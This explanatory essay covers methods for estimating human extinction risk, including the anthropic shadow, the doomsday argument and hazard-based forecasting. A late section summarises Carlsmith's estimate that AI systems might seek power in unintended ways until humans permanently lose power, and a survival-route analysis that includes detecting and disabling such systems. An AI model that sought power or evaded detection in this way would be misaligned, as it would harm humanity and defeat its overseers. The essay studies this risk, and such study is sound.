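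A defender of the anthropic shadow could answer that Jill is biased too, because the number of people who ever live depends on the eruptions. Thomas compares her with Jacob, who flips a coin to find out how often it lands heads. His dog Gemma sometimes barks when she sees heads. This time Jacob gets some heads, but Gemma never barks. Heads correspond to eruptions, and a bark to a fatal one. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from Gemma's silence, because her chance of barking depends only on how many heads she saw, so he should estimate the coin's bias as if she weren't there.

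Unlike barking, a fatal eruption changes how many people exist. Thomas thinks this difference should not matter, since we ordinarily set our credences by known chances without asking how many people will be born as a result. He admits that this step is controversial. Someone who tries to reason as if they didn't yet know which person they are may get a different answer, and the case of many inhabited planets depends on whether the difference matters.

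### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

The mathematics is the same for the volcano and the coin. Suppose that in n periods there were k eruptions, none of them fatal. For any one order of events, the eruptions contribute p^k, the quiet periods contribute (1 − p)^(n−k), and surviving every eruption contributes q^k. If C is the number of possible orders, the chance of the whole record is

L(p) = C × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k.

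Neither C nor q^k depends on p, so they can't affect which value of p makes the record most probable. To find that value, take the logarithm and set its slope to zero:

k/p − (n − k)/(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = k/n.

The best-supported chance of an eruption is the frequency of eruptions in the record, however deadly they are. With enough periods, Jack should become confident that the true chance is close to that frequency. Ćirković and colleagues' own paper contains a formula of the same form, where it extends its example to a series of disasters. The two sides therefore agree about the chance of getting the record but disagree about how to use it.

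The shadow appears if we divide L(p) by the chance of surviving all n periods, which is (1 − p + pq)^n. This treats survival as background, something we take for granted before we look at the record, and asks only how common such a record is among survivors. The result peaks where

pq / (1 − p + pq) = k/n.

With q = 0.1 and a frequency of 1/11, that happens at p = 1/2, which is 5.5 times the frequency.

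Take a record of 11 periods with one eruption, keep q at 0.1, and compare the two answers:

| | If p = 1/11 | If p = 1/2 | Which value it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 9.9% | 39% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Chance of surviving with exactly one eruption | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

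Ćirković and colleagues are right that, among survivors, a quiet history is less reassuring than it looks. But people who use only the middle row ignore the much stronger evidence in the top row. Thomas compares this to base-rate neglect, such as interpreting a medical test result without considering how common the disease is.

The example of the 200 planets can mislead in the same way. We knew that p was 0.5 and worked out what the survivors would see, whereas a forecaster knows what the survivors see and wants to find p.

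In the extreme case, an event always kills everyone. Then q is zero, the record never contains such an event, and L(p) becomes (1 − p)^n, which is largest when p is zero. An estimate of exactly zero will almost certainly be too low, but this has nothing to do with observers. The same would be true if someone estimated a coin's chance of heads as zero after 1,000 tails in a row. A forecaster can avoid the mistake by giving an upper limit on p, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did.

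### What happens to the earlier limits

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had worried about the anthropic shadow themselves. A species may need a long time to develop language, writing and science, in which case anyone able to study its survival record will necessarily find a long one. To test how much this mattered, they calculated how far their limits on extinction risk would move if survival through that period were not counted as evidence of low risk.

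The simplest model assumes that a species has the same chance each year of gaining the ability to do science. The million-to-one limit then rises by a factor of only about 1.2, even if that ability usually takes billions of years to appear. This is because, if extinction were very likely, the few species that became scientific would have done so unusually fast, so their histories would be short. For example, if species typically lasted 1,000 years, the few that became scientific would usually have a record of about 1,000 years, whereas ours is 200 times longer.

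The limit fails only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop. If it always takes 200,000 years, every species that studies its past will find that it has survived at least that long, and on this method its record provides no information about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found such a rigid timetable implausible. At a rate of one extinction per 10,000 years, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about 1 in 485 million (they give 1 in 200 million). They argue that anyone who accepts that much luck in surviving should also accept that a species could be lucky enough to develop science early. Archaeology gives them some support, since some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

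Thomas's answer is simpler, and it works even with the rigid timetable. We know that humans have survived for 200,000 years and became scientific within that time. The chance of both is e^(−mt) multiplied by the chance that a species which survives that long becomes scientific. For natural hazards, the chance of becoming scientific given survival doesn't depend on m, so it cancels when we compare rates, and the original limits still hold.

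He makes the same change to Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation, counting as evidence all 13.7 billion years that our region of space has lasted since the Big Bang. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the rate of sterilising events then falls from one per 2.5 billion years to one per 4.5 billion. The supposed correction for bias had therefore made the universe look more dangerous than the evidence warranted.

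### Whether survivors can learn from surviving

Many people still feel that survival can't be evidence for the survivors, since everyone alive to look will see that they survived. Will Howard illustrated this worry with a game in a comment on Rose (2024), a forum post that opened a discussion of Thomas's paper *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* under the same title. Jack draws balls from a jar, replacing each one, and loses if he ever draws red. After many rounds, the organiser offers him a choice between one more draw and a fixed 10% chance of losing. Jack can only reach this point if he has seen no red balls, so Howard argued that he should ignore the draws and rely on whatever he believed about the jar at the start.

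An example with invented numbers shows why this is wrong. Suppose 1,000 people play, half with a jar that is 2% red and half with one that is 30% red, and nobody knows which jar they have. After ten draws, about 409 of the first group remain and about 14 of the second. All the survivors have seen the same thing, but 97% of them have the safer jar. Their average risk on another draw is about 3%, so they should draw again rather than accept the 10%. Howard simulated his own example, found that ordinary Bayesian reasoning gave Jack the best strategy there too, and withdrew the objection.

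The game doesn't settle every philosophical question, because its players existed before they began to draw, while we exist only because the history of life produced us. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes an ongoing dispute about whether to count the existence of life as evidence or take it for granted. It grants that we could not have observed a lifeless world, but denies that this resolves the question. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) favours reasoning from all the evidence a person has, including, in principle, all their memories. Applied to extinction, that approach fits Thomas's view, since our evidence includes the fact that people have survived.

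Selection does bias some conclusions from our record, such as those about other planets. In the same forum discussion, Scott Alexander pointed out that most planets probably can't support life, and that we shouldn't be surprised to find ourselves on one that can. Another commenter, Trammell, agreed that the Earth's long history doesn't show that planets in general are safe. But that history is still evidence about the Earth, whose future we are trying to predict.

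### If there are many inhabited planets

The best remaining defence of the anthropic shadow starts from the size of the universe. If there are enough planets, some will have living observers at our stage of history even if catastrophes are very common, so the existence of such observers is no evidence that catastrophes are rare. Whether *our* survival is evidence depends on how we should think of ourselves among these observers.

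Lukas Finnveden worked out a small case in the forum discussion. Each of two planets faces either a 50% or a 10% risk that a catastrophe ends life there after the first period, with equal initial credence in the two risk levels. For someone alive in the second period, ordinary updating lowers the credence in the high risk from 50% to 36%. Finnveden gets the same answer from the self-indication assumption, on which one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers. The self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if drawn at random from all actual observers of their kind, gives 39%. With a full anthropic shadow, the credence would stay at 50%.

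So a second planet makes survival slightly weaker evidence under one of the two assumptions. Trammell replied that this small gap is not really an anthropic shadow. It remains because the self-sampling assumption already favoured the high risk in the first period, since being among the early people is less surprising in a world with fewer people. That is the doomsday argument, which is separate and concerns our place in history. Finnveden found this reply convincing.

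A full anthropic shadow does return if people compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of their planet's history. With many planets, somebody reaches that stage whatever the risk, so this choice amounts to dividing by the chance of survival. But it is hard to justify choosing that group. Lacki notes in *The Noonday Argument* (2021) that there is no consensus on whom to count, with proposals ranging from all sentient beings to people exactly like oneself. Finnveden and Trammell found no argument for the narrow choice in Ćirković and colleagues' paper.

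Even the narrow choice fails if some planets are safer than others. Suppose half of a million planets face a 50% risk of extinction in each period and the other half face 10%. After ten periods, about 490 of the dangerous planets still have life, compared with about 174,000 of the safer ones, so a survivor picked at random is almost certainly on a safer planet. The shadow returns only if the unknown risk is the same everywhere, as it might be for vacuum decay, which depends on the laws of physics. Local hazards such as volcanoes vary from planet to planet, so the existence of many worlds gives us little reason to distrust our own record of them.

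### The overinflated balloon

Before Thomas's paper appeared, Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors had defended the idea of the shadow. They argued that even a strong shadow would probably shorten the Earth's habitable future by only a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years. They worried instead about "anthropic fragility", the possibility that a catastrophe is long overdue, that we have escaped it by luck, and that a small human action could set it off. Their main example is a runaway greenhouse effect. Volcanic disasters and changes in the sun might have brought the Earth close to one many times, but we would see only a history in which it never happened.

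In one of their illustrations, a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core has a 50% chance of destroying all life in each 100 million years, which gives life a half-life of 100 million years. The chance that life lasts 4.5 billion years is then 1 in 2⁴⁵, or about one in 35 trillion. Turchin replies that the origin of life may have been just as improbable on any given planet, and that with enough planets such things happen somewhere. But if we count our survival as evidence, it favours a half-life of 4.5 billion years over one of 100 million by about 18 trillion to one. Turchin's conclusion holds only if vast numbers of planets share the same danger and we compare ourselves only with the survivors.

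The anthropic shadow is a selection effect. It can explain why survivors find no fatal catastrophe in their past, but it does not prevent a future one. People sometimes use it as if it did. When *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) applied the idea to world politics, a commenter compared it to believing that a God-given psychic power protects civilisation from extinction.

We can worry that the climate is fragile without appealing to the anthropic shadow, the idea that our record understates past catastrophes because we could not have observed any that prevented our existence. A balloon that has lasted for hours in a quiet room may still burst when a pin touches it, because those hours are good evidence only about how it fares in a quiet room. Similarly, the Earth's past is evidence about the climate under past conditions, but much weaker evidence about what happens if people change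 the atmosphere faster than it has changed before.

### Hazards without a long record

The long record therefore supports a low risk from nature, with or without any of the more plausible corrections for selection. But it provides very little evidence about dangers that people have created. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues restrict their limit to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit excludes nuclear war and engineered microorganisms, neither of which our ancestors faced in 200,000 years of survival.

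The record still gives a starting point for natural hazards that modern life has made worse. Suppose someone claims that natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. Given the record's limits on natural risk, they must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have raised the risk at least 14-fold, or at least 870-fold under the strictest limit. They can then look for evidence of an increase that large.

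Nuclear war has no natural baseline to multiply. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, a one-in-three chance of war implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year, over four times the upper limit of 1 in 14,000 for all natural causes combined. But both inputs are guesses, and eight decades of survival provide little evidence for correcting them.

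The dispute about the shadow hardly matters here. If 99.9% of nuclear wars would leave survivors, someone would almost always be left to remember one, and Ćirković and colleagues' own formula gives a correction of at most 0.1%. The absence of such a war since 1945 is therefore ordinary evidence about how likely war is. For a technology that would kill everyone the first time it went wrong, the correction could be large, but the survival record provides little evidence in the first place. Eight decades without extinction favour a risk of 0.1% per decade over one of 10% by 2.3 to 1 if Thomas is right, and favour neither if he is wrong. For a hazard only ten years old, even his method gives a ratio of just 1.1 to 1.

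## Whether our place in history predicts how long we have left

Forecasters can learn very little about new dangers from humanity's record of survival. People who use the doomsday argument try to avoid this problem by forecasting extinction without studying any hazard. They start only from an estimate of how many humans have lived so far. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed the best-known version, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott independently developed a different one.

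### The Carter-Leslie version

Suppose we number every human in order of birth and call each person's number their birth rank. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, puts ours at about 100 billion, though he allows for an error of up to a factor of three either way. The argument then runs:

1. You should reason as if you were a random sample from all the humans who will ever live.
2. So if the total is N, your chance of having any particular birth rank up to N is 1/N.
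3. Your actual birth rank is therefore more probable if the total is small than if it is large.
4. By Bayes' theorem, learning your birth rank should raise your credence in a small total.

Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, works through an example with two possible totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Suppose that after considering asteroids, wars and other threats you give the smaller total a credence of 5%. Your birth rank is 1,000 times more probable on the smaller total, so

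P(small | rank) = (0.05 / 200 billion) / (0.05 / 200 billion + 0.95 / 200 trillion) = 0.05 / 0.05095 ≈ 0.98.

Bostrom uses a birth rank of 60 billion, but any rank possible under both totals gives the same result. That result is also less immediate than it sounds, because at today's rate of about 140 million births a year, another 100 billion births would take about 700 years.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which Bostrom defends with a thought experiment. In a dungeon with 100 numbered cells, a machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine stops. If it lands heads, the machine creates 99 more people, one in each of the other cells. You wake up knowing all this but not your cell number, so you give tails a probability of 50%. Then you step outside and find that you were in cell 1. That was certain on tails but had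 only a 1% chance on heads, so your probability for tails should rise to about 99%. Bostrom also argues that cosmologists need the premise. In a large enough universe, somebody somewhere makes every possible observation, including very misleading ones, so our evidence can count against a theory only if we assume that we are probably not among the observers who are misled.

### Gott's version

In *A grim reckoning* (1997), Gott recalls visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He knew little about Cold War politics, so he assumed only that his visit came at a random moment in the wall's life. He then had a 50% chance of seeing it in the middle half of that life, in which case it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The wall came down 20 years later, within that range.

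For 95% confidence he used the middle 95% of the lifetime. If t is the age of something and T is its total lifetime, then

0.025T < t < 0.975T, which gives t/39 < T − t < 39t.

*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so Gott estimated that it would last at least 5,100 more years but no more than 7.8 million. He had published the equivalent limits on our total lifetime, 0.2 to 8 million years, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

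Carter and Leslie adjust the forecaster's existing probability of extinction, which comes from studying hazards, whereas Gott's original method doesn't use one. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, treats this as a mistake, since Bayes' theorem requires a prior. Gott later supplied a prior that makes a lifetime equally likely to fall in any tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 years, up to a limit as high as 10^5,000,000 years. Olum replies that nobody believes this about ordinary things. Under that prior, the Berlin Wall had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting between one year and 100,000 years.

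Gott's method also gives very different answers in years and in births. On his assumption, the chance that the remaining future is shorter than x is x / (t + x), where t is the length of the past. With 200,000 years behind us, the chance of extinction within the next century is 100 / 200,100, or 0.05%. With 100 billion births behind us and 14 billion due in the next century, it is 14 / 114, or about 12%. The second figure is about 250 times the first because the population has grown so much. Gott's reasoning about a "random moment" supports counting years, while the idea that each of us is a random human supports counting births, and he has used both.

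Gott's predictions have done well on other subjects. By 1997, 36 of the 44 New York shows on his list had closed, all within his limits. In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports a 94.55% success rate for predicting the remaining time in office of 313 world leaders. Olum examined 20 years of Broadway runs to find out why the method worked. Beyond the first few months, the lengths happened to follow a curve that makes Gott's formula roughly right. The formula did badly for short runs. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156, but the true figure was about 78%. The method fails altogether for a radioactive atom, because the atom's age has no bearing on how long it has left. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, finds "a grain of truth" in Gott's method but denies that it has universal predictive power. Its success with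 shows and politicians depends on how long they tend to last, and nobody has comparable data on intelligent species.

### How the shift can cancel

The first premise of the Carter-Leslie argument is the self-sampling assumption applied to humans. The main rival to that assumption is the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. Olum combines the two assumptions. In Bostrom's example, the larger total has 1,000 times as many people as the smaller one, so the fact that we exist favours it by 1,000 to 1. Our birth rank then favours the smaller total by the same amount, and the two effects cancel.

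| Stage | Odds, large total to small | Credence in the small total |
|---|---|---|
| After studying the hazards | 19 to 1 | 5% |
| After adding "I exist" (self-indication) | 19,000 to 1 | 0.005% |
| After adding the birth rank as well | 19 to 1 | 5% |
| Birth rank alone, without self-indication | 1 to 53 | 98% |

Olum illustrates the disagreement with an experimenter who tosses a coin and puts one person in each of ten rooms on heads, or 1,000 rooms on tails. You are in one of the first ten. If she chose her subjects at random from a large pool, you were 100 times more likely to be chosen on tails but, once chosen, 100 times less likely to be in the first ten rooms. These effects cancel, so the probability of heads remains 50%. If she had instead promised you a place however the coin fell, your being there tells you nothing about the toss, and your room number makes heads 99% likely. The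 doomsday argument works only if our existence is like the second case. Olum finds that implausible because the experimenter could not have made the same promise to all 1,000 people.

Being born may not resemble selection from a pool, since no crowd of possible people was waiting for a place. Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, shows why this matters with two cellblocks, one with two cells and one with six. If both blocks are full and you find yourself in a cell numbered 2, you are equally likely to be in either block. If someone first picks a block at random and then a prisoner from it, and that prisoner is in cell 2, the small block is three times as likely. Garisto considers the assumptions needed for a doomsday effect somewhat unreasonable. But picking a block first seems the closer parallel, because only one of humanity's possible futures will happen, unless we count people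 who might have existed alongside those who do.

### Too many observers

The self-indication assumption also has an awkward consequence, which Olum discusses using an example from Bostrom. Physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a universe a trillion times larger, with a trillion times as many observers. They are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories, but a presumptuous philosopher tells them not to bother because the larger universe is already a trillion times more likely. Most people think the philosopher is wrong.

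Olum is willing to accept the philosopher's conclusion if the theories really were equally likely beforehand. He adds that we might reasonably give a theory a lower prior the larger the universe it proposes, which would cancel the effect. But applying the same discount to large human populations would bring the doomsday shift back, so Olum needs a reason to discount large universes and not long futures. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* rejects self-indication because of such cases and keeps the factor of 1/N, describing it as mild and easily outweighed by strong evidence. That is true when the totals are close, such as 200 billion and 400 billion people, which differ by a factor of two. Between 200 billion and 200 trillion, the factor is 1,000.

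The assumption that we are typical also seems to conflict with observation. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum supposes that 10% of existing civilisations have spread across their galaxies and that each of these has a billion times our population. All but about one observer in 100 million would then belong to a large civilisation, yet we belong to a small one. Gott takes our position as evidence that very few civilisations ever spread. This would fit the doomsday argument, but Olum points out that fewer than one in a billion would have to succeed, and the argument doesn't explain why. Nine independent obstacles that each stopped 90% of civilisations would be enough, which he considers a stretch but perhaps the best explanation available. Self-indication doesn't solve the problem, because it favours a crowded universe. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*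 (2026) notes that this fits badly with our having heard from no other civilisation.

### Who counts as an observer

Anyone who reasons as a random observer has to choose a reference class, the set of observers they imagine being drawn from. In one of Olum's examples, God tosses a coin and creates ten humans on heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. You know that you are one of the humans. If chimpanzees belong to the reference class, you should be 99% sure of heads. If they don't, you should stay at 50%. Your confidence in heads therefore depends on whether chimpanzees are clever enough to count as observers, even though you already know you are human.

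For extinction, it is unclear whether the reference class should include descendants who differ greatly from us. If it includes only people much like us, it could stop growing because later people had changed, even though humanity had not died out. Gott includes such descendants, and asks why he isn't an intelligent machine if vast numbers of them will succeed us.

Simpson thinks the choice of reference class is harmless. He imagines ranking people by the latitude of their birthplace while knowing only what lies south of his own. The number born south of him is a reasonable guide to the number born north, whether he considers Scotland, Britain or the world. The answers differ but don't conflict, because each class has its own total. He does rule out classes chosen with recent landmarks in mind, such as everyone born since the invention of nuclear weapons. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings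 twice*, adds that every inference from frequencies requires a choice of class, so the doomsday argument is no worse in this respect than the rest of statistics.

These replies rebut the charge of inconsistency. But a forecaster is asking about one particular class, and has to decide what counts as human before getting any answer from the argument.

### When the chances are already known

This reasoning has some of its strangest consequences when a large future population depends on an event whose probability we already know. Bostrom imagines Adam and Eve, who know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent assures them that the risk of pregnancy is less than one in a billion, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence for them to be the first two of billions of people. If we accept the self-sampling assumption and include all humans in the reference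 class, the serpent is right, whatever Eve knows about reproduction. Bostrom tries to show that such cases are less damaging than they look, while Olum finds it simpler to conclude that the reasoning is wrong.

*Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas, 2021) challenges the doomsday argument. Suppose there is a known 50% chance that humanity dies out early, after 100 billion people, and otherwise 100 quadrillion people will live. You then learn that you are the 70 billionth. According to the doomsday argument, this should raise your odds of early extinction by a factor of a million. Thomas thinks your credence in early extinction should stay at 50%.

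Both sides agree that known chances should guide credences, but they disagree about when to apply them. Doomsday reasoners set their credence to 50% while imagining that they don't know which human they are, then update on their birth rank. Thomas sets it to 50% with the birth rank already known, because people ordinarily apply known chances while knowing who they are and when they live. His approach implies that someone with no idea which human they were should be almost certain of a long future, which is odd, but nobody has ever been in that position. Thomas also doesn't need to treat our existence as evidence, a step he considers poorly motivated.

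This doesn't settle the matter directly, because nobody knows the chance of human extinction. Thomas suggests that ordinary judgements of plausibility work in the same way. This is a strong reply, because a forecaster who considers wars and pathogens and puts the chance of extinction at 5% already knows that she lives in the twenty-first century. If the short and long futures differ only in what happens from now on, learning her exact birth rank should hardly change her estimate.

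Thomas admits that his principle still has a problem in a vast universe, where there may be distant copies of us with exactly the same evidence. The principle favours theories with more of these copies, much as the presumptuous philosopher would. *Against Self-Location* (2024) defends a more permissive view. If no physical process put us in our place in the world, we may have credences about where that place is, but rationality doesn't require us to. On that view, nobody has to accept the doomsday argument's starting point.

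### A yearly risk of 0.2%

Simpson tries to revive the argument in a form that self-indication can't cancel. He treats each civilisation as an urn and each observer as a numbered ball. He then pools all the balls, and we draw one numbered r. A preference for more observers overall doesn't imply that our ball came from a large urn, because many small urns can hold as many balls as a few large ones, and the small urns together contain more balls numbered r.

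To get a forecast, he has to assume how the sizes of civilisations vary. He uses a Pareto distribution, which also fits the populations of cities, so that many civilisations are small and a few are enormous. He also assumes that the minimum size is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range. The probability of a total N is then proportional to 1/N² for any N above r, and the chance that humanity ends before another B births is B / (B + r).

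Assuming that r, the number of people born so far, is about 100 billion and that births stay at 140 million a year, Simpson finds a 13% chance that humanity won't survive the century and an even chance that it lasts another 700 years or so. He puts the yearly risk above 0.2%, although 13% over the 84 years from 2016 to 2100 is closer to 0.17%. Either figure is more than 20 times the upper limit on natural extinction risk, which is 1 in 14,000 a year based on our 200,000-year survival record, so nearly all of the danger would have to come from something new.

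The weak point of Simpson's argument is the smooth distribution it assumes. Olum thinks a sensible forecast has two peaks, because a species that survives its most dangerous period may spread through the galaxy and become very hard to destroy. Nobody has observed a second civilisation, so no data favour Simpson's distribution over Olum's.

### Importance instead of birth rank

Mogensen accepts that the original argument fails but offers another based on how important we are. Many writers believe that we live in a brief period when people can destroy humanity or secure its future. If they are right, people alive now have unusual influence over everything that follows.

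Suppose 10 billion people live during this period, and nobody before or after matters as much. If humanity dies out soon, after 100 billion people have lived, one person in ten is this important. If 100 trillion people ever live, one in 10,000 is. Being this important is therefore 1,000 times as likely if humanity dies out early, which again raises a 5% credence in early extinction to 98%.

Mogensen argues that self-indication doesn't cancel this shift as well, because another fact already offsets it. Each of us knows "I am here now", and exactly one person occupies this place on either hypothesis. He thinks this fact favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, which cancels the effect of self-indication. It also implies that we were born before anyone who exists only in the longer future, so our birth rank adds no further evidence, but our importance still does because the fact doesn't imply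 it.

This step is doubtful. If "here" means a particular place on Earth in this century, whoever occupies it is equally important on both hypotheses, and there is no second shift. If "here" doesn't tell us which place we occupy, everyone who ever lives knows the same thing, and it is hard to see why knowing it should favour a small total. Thomas's approach would also block the argument, provided we set our credences already knowing that we live in this period.

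Mogensen suggests an answer that doesn't require changing our estimate of the chance of survival. We may be much less important than we think, because we can't noticeably change the risk. He leans towards this answer, though he is unsure what it would mean for efforts to prevent extinction.

### What a forecaster can use

Examples with only two possible totals exaggerate the shift. Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, starts with equal credence in every total up to a very large limit. After updating on our birth rank, a total of exactly 100 billion is about as probable as the range of 1,000 totals around 100 trillion. Each small total becomes more probable relative to each large one, but there are far more large totals, so a long future can still be more likely overall. Schwarz also points out that we know much more than our birth rank, including how the population has been growing and why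 that growth may stop.

A forecaster who is unsure whether the argument works can still calculate how much it would change her forecast. Suppose she estimates a 1% risk of extinction by 2100 from studying hazards, and gives 10% credence to Simpson's method, which puts the risk at 13%. Her combined estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 13%, or 2.2%. Because that 10% credence more than doubles her forecast, she should also report the 1% separately for readers who reject the philosophical principle behind the method.

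The argument matters far more for forecasts that vast numbers of people will live in the future. Simpson's formula gives only a 0.05% chance that more than 200 trillion humans will ever live, so anyone who expects our descendants to fill the galaxy has to reject either his assumptions or the reasoning behind them.

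## Where a probability without precedent can come from

Most researchers who estimate the risk of extinction study particular hazards instead of relying on our place in history, as the doomsday argument does. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published estimates for extinction, collapse and similar catastrophes. They gave the doomsday argument their lowest mark for rigour, although they thought it could help people choose a starting credence. Every other method also had at least one serious weakness, including the common methods of counting past cases, extrapolating from smaller disasters, multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a scenario, and asking experts.

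### Counting past cases

A forecaster can estimate an event's probability from how often it has happened in a reference class. Human extinction has never happened, so our own record gives only an upper limit on its probability, such as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' 1 in 870,000 a year.

Single hazards have longer lists of cases, but researchers disagree about how to read them. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that eruptions as large as Toba's happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years, a hundredfold range. Such counts also measure how often the hazard occurs, not how often it would cause extinction. Astronomers have traced the orbits of about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and put the chance of one hitting the Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. But most such impacts would probably leave survivors. Scholars disagree about whether humans would survive another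 impact like that of the ten-kilometre asteroid that struck when the dinosaurs died out, and some think that groups of them would.

New hazards have no obvious reference class. Infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, so a forecaster could start from those cases when estimating the risk from an engineered pathogen. But few of those species lived on every continent, none had vaccines, and none of the diseases were engineered.

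### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Where nobody has seen the largest disasters, forecasters can look for a pattern in the smaller ones. The number of deaths often follows a power law, in which the chance that an event kills at least x people is

P(at least x deaths) = C × x^(−a).

Researchers fit the constants C and a to the data. On a graph where both axes go up in factors of ten, the formula gives a straight line, and a is its steepness.

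Researchers found such a line in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended it to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously, because the pattern held over three factors of ten and the extrapolation covers another seven. The steepness also varied from 1.5 to 3 over the period. Changing it from 1.5 to 3, with the line held fixed at the largest attacks in the data, lowers the probability of extinction by a factor of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion.

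The terrorists in the data mostly used guns and bombs, and nobody could kill eight billion people with any number of those. That would take a different kind of weapon, such as a pathogen that spreads by itself, and the line contains almost no information about how likely such an attack is.

Extrapolation works much better for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and the same physics governs the large ones. Scientists have also used data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how much energy an impact would need to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Together, these findings give the probability of a global famine, but someone still has to judge whether the famine would kill everyone.

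### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

An unprecedented event may need several things to happen, some of which are easier to assess than the event itself. The chance that A and B both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

and a longer chain works the same way. The best-known example for AI comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the risk by 2070 in six steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened.

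| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
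| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. That includes outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered, so the figure for extinction would be lower. Carlsmith regarded the numbers as subjective and unstable, and by 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five steps raises the original 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%.

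People who multiply steps often forget to make each one conditional on the steps before it. In 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won, and Silver later accepted that the estimate had been far too low. titotal suggests that the stages were correlated. A candidate who survives the first stage is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the next should rise. With a 50% chance at the first stage and 80% at each of the other five, Trump's chance would have been 16%.

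Even a two-step calculation can produce enormous disagreement. Beard and colleagues describe two research groups who estimated the chance that experiments on influenza would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that biosecurity then fails, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. If the disagreement was split equally between the two inputs, the groups' estimates of each input differed by a factor of more than 3,000.

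A chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, avoid this by starting from the ways humanity could survive. AI might stop improving for technical reasons, people might ban further progress, powerful systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable those that do. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance is 50%, the risk is 6%, and if each is 90%, the risk is 66%.

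This method has the opposite bias, because the forecaster may overlook a way to survive. One possible way is a world where many powerful AI systems keep one another in check. Leonard Dung's *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* therefore proposes using both methods. An incomplete list of ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound on the risk, and an incomplete list of ways to survive gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong. This check is useful, but the bounds hold only if the probabilities of the listed steps are right. If Carlsmith was too pessimistic about his six steps, the true risk could be below 5% even if he left out other routes.

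### What a nuclear close call reveals

Eight decades without a nuclear war are only weak evidence of how likely one is, but close calls provide more evidence. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

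Suppose, with invented numbers, that we don't know whether alarms like the one Petrov faced happen in one year out of 10 or one year out of 100, and that one alarm in ten leads to war. A year without war then has a probability of 99% if alarms are frequent and 99.9% if they are rare, so we learn almost nothing about their frequency from it. A year with an alarm and no war has a probability of 9% if alarms are frequent and 0.9% if they are rare, so Petrov's alarm, which didn't lead to war, would favour frequent alarms by 10 to 1.

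A close call that ends peacefully is also mild evidence that the safeguards work. A peaceful ending is 1.8 times as likely if one alarm in ten leads to war as it is if one in two does. So a close call should usually make us think that alarms are more common than we had assumed, and that each is somewhat less dangerous. We remain unsure how dangerous, because every alarm so far has ended peacefully. Ten peaceful endings favour a 1% chance of war per alarm over a 10% chance by only 2.6 to 1.

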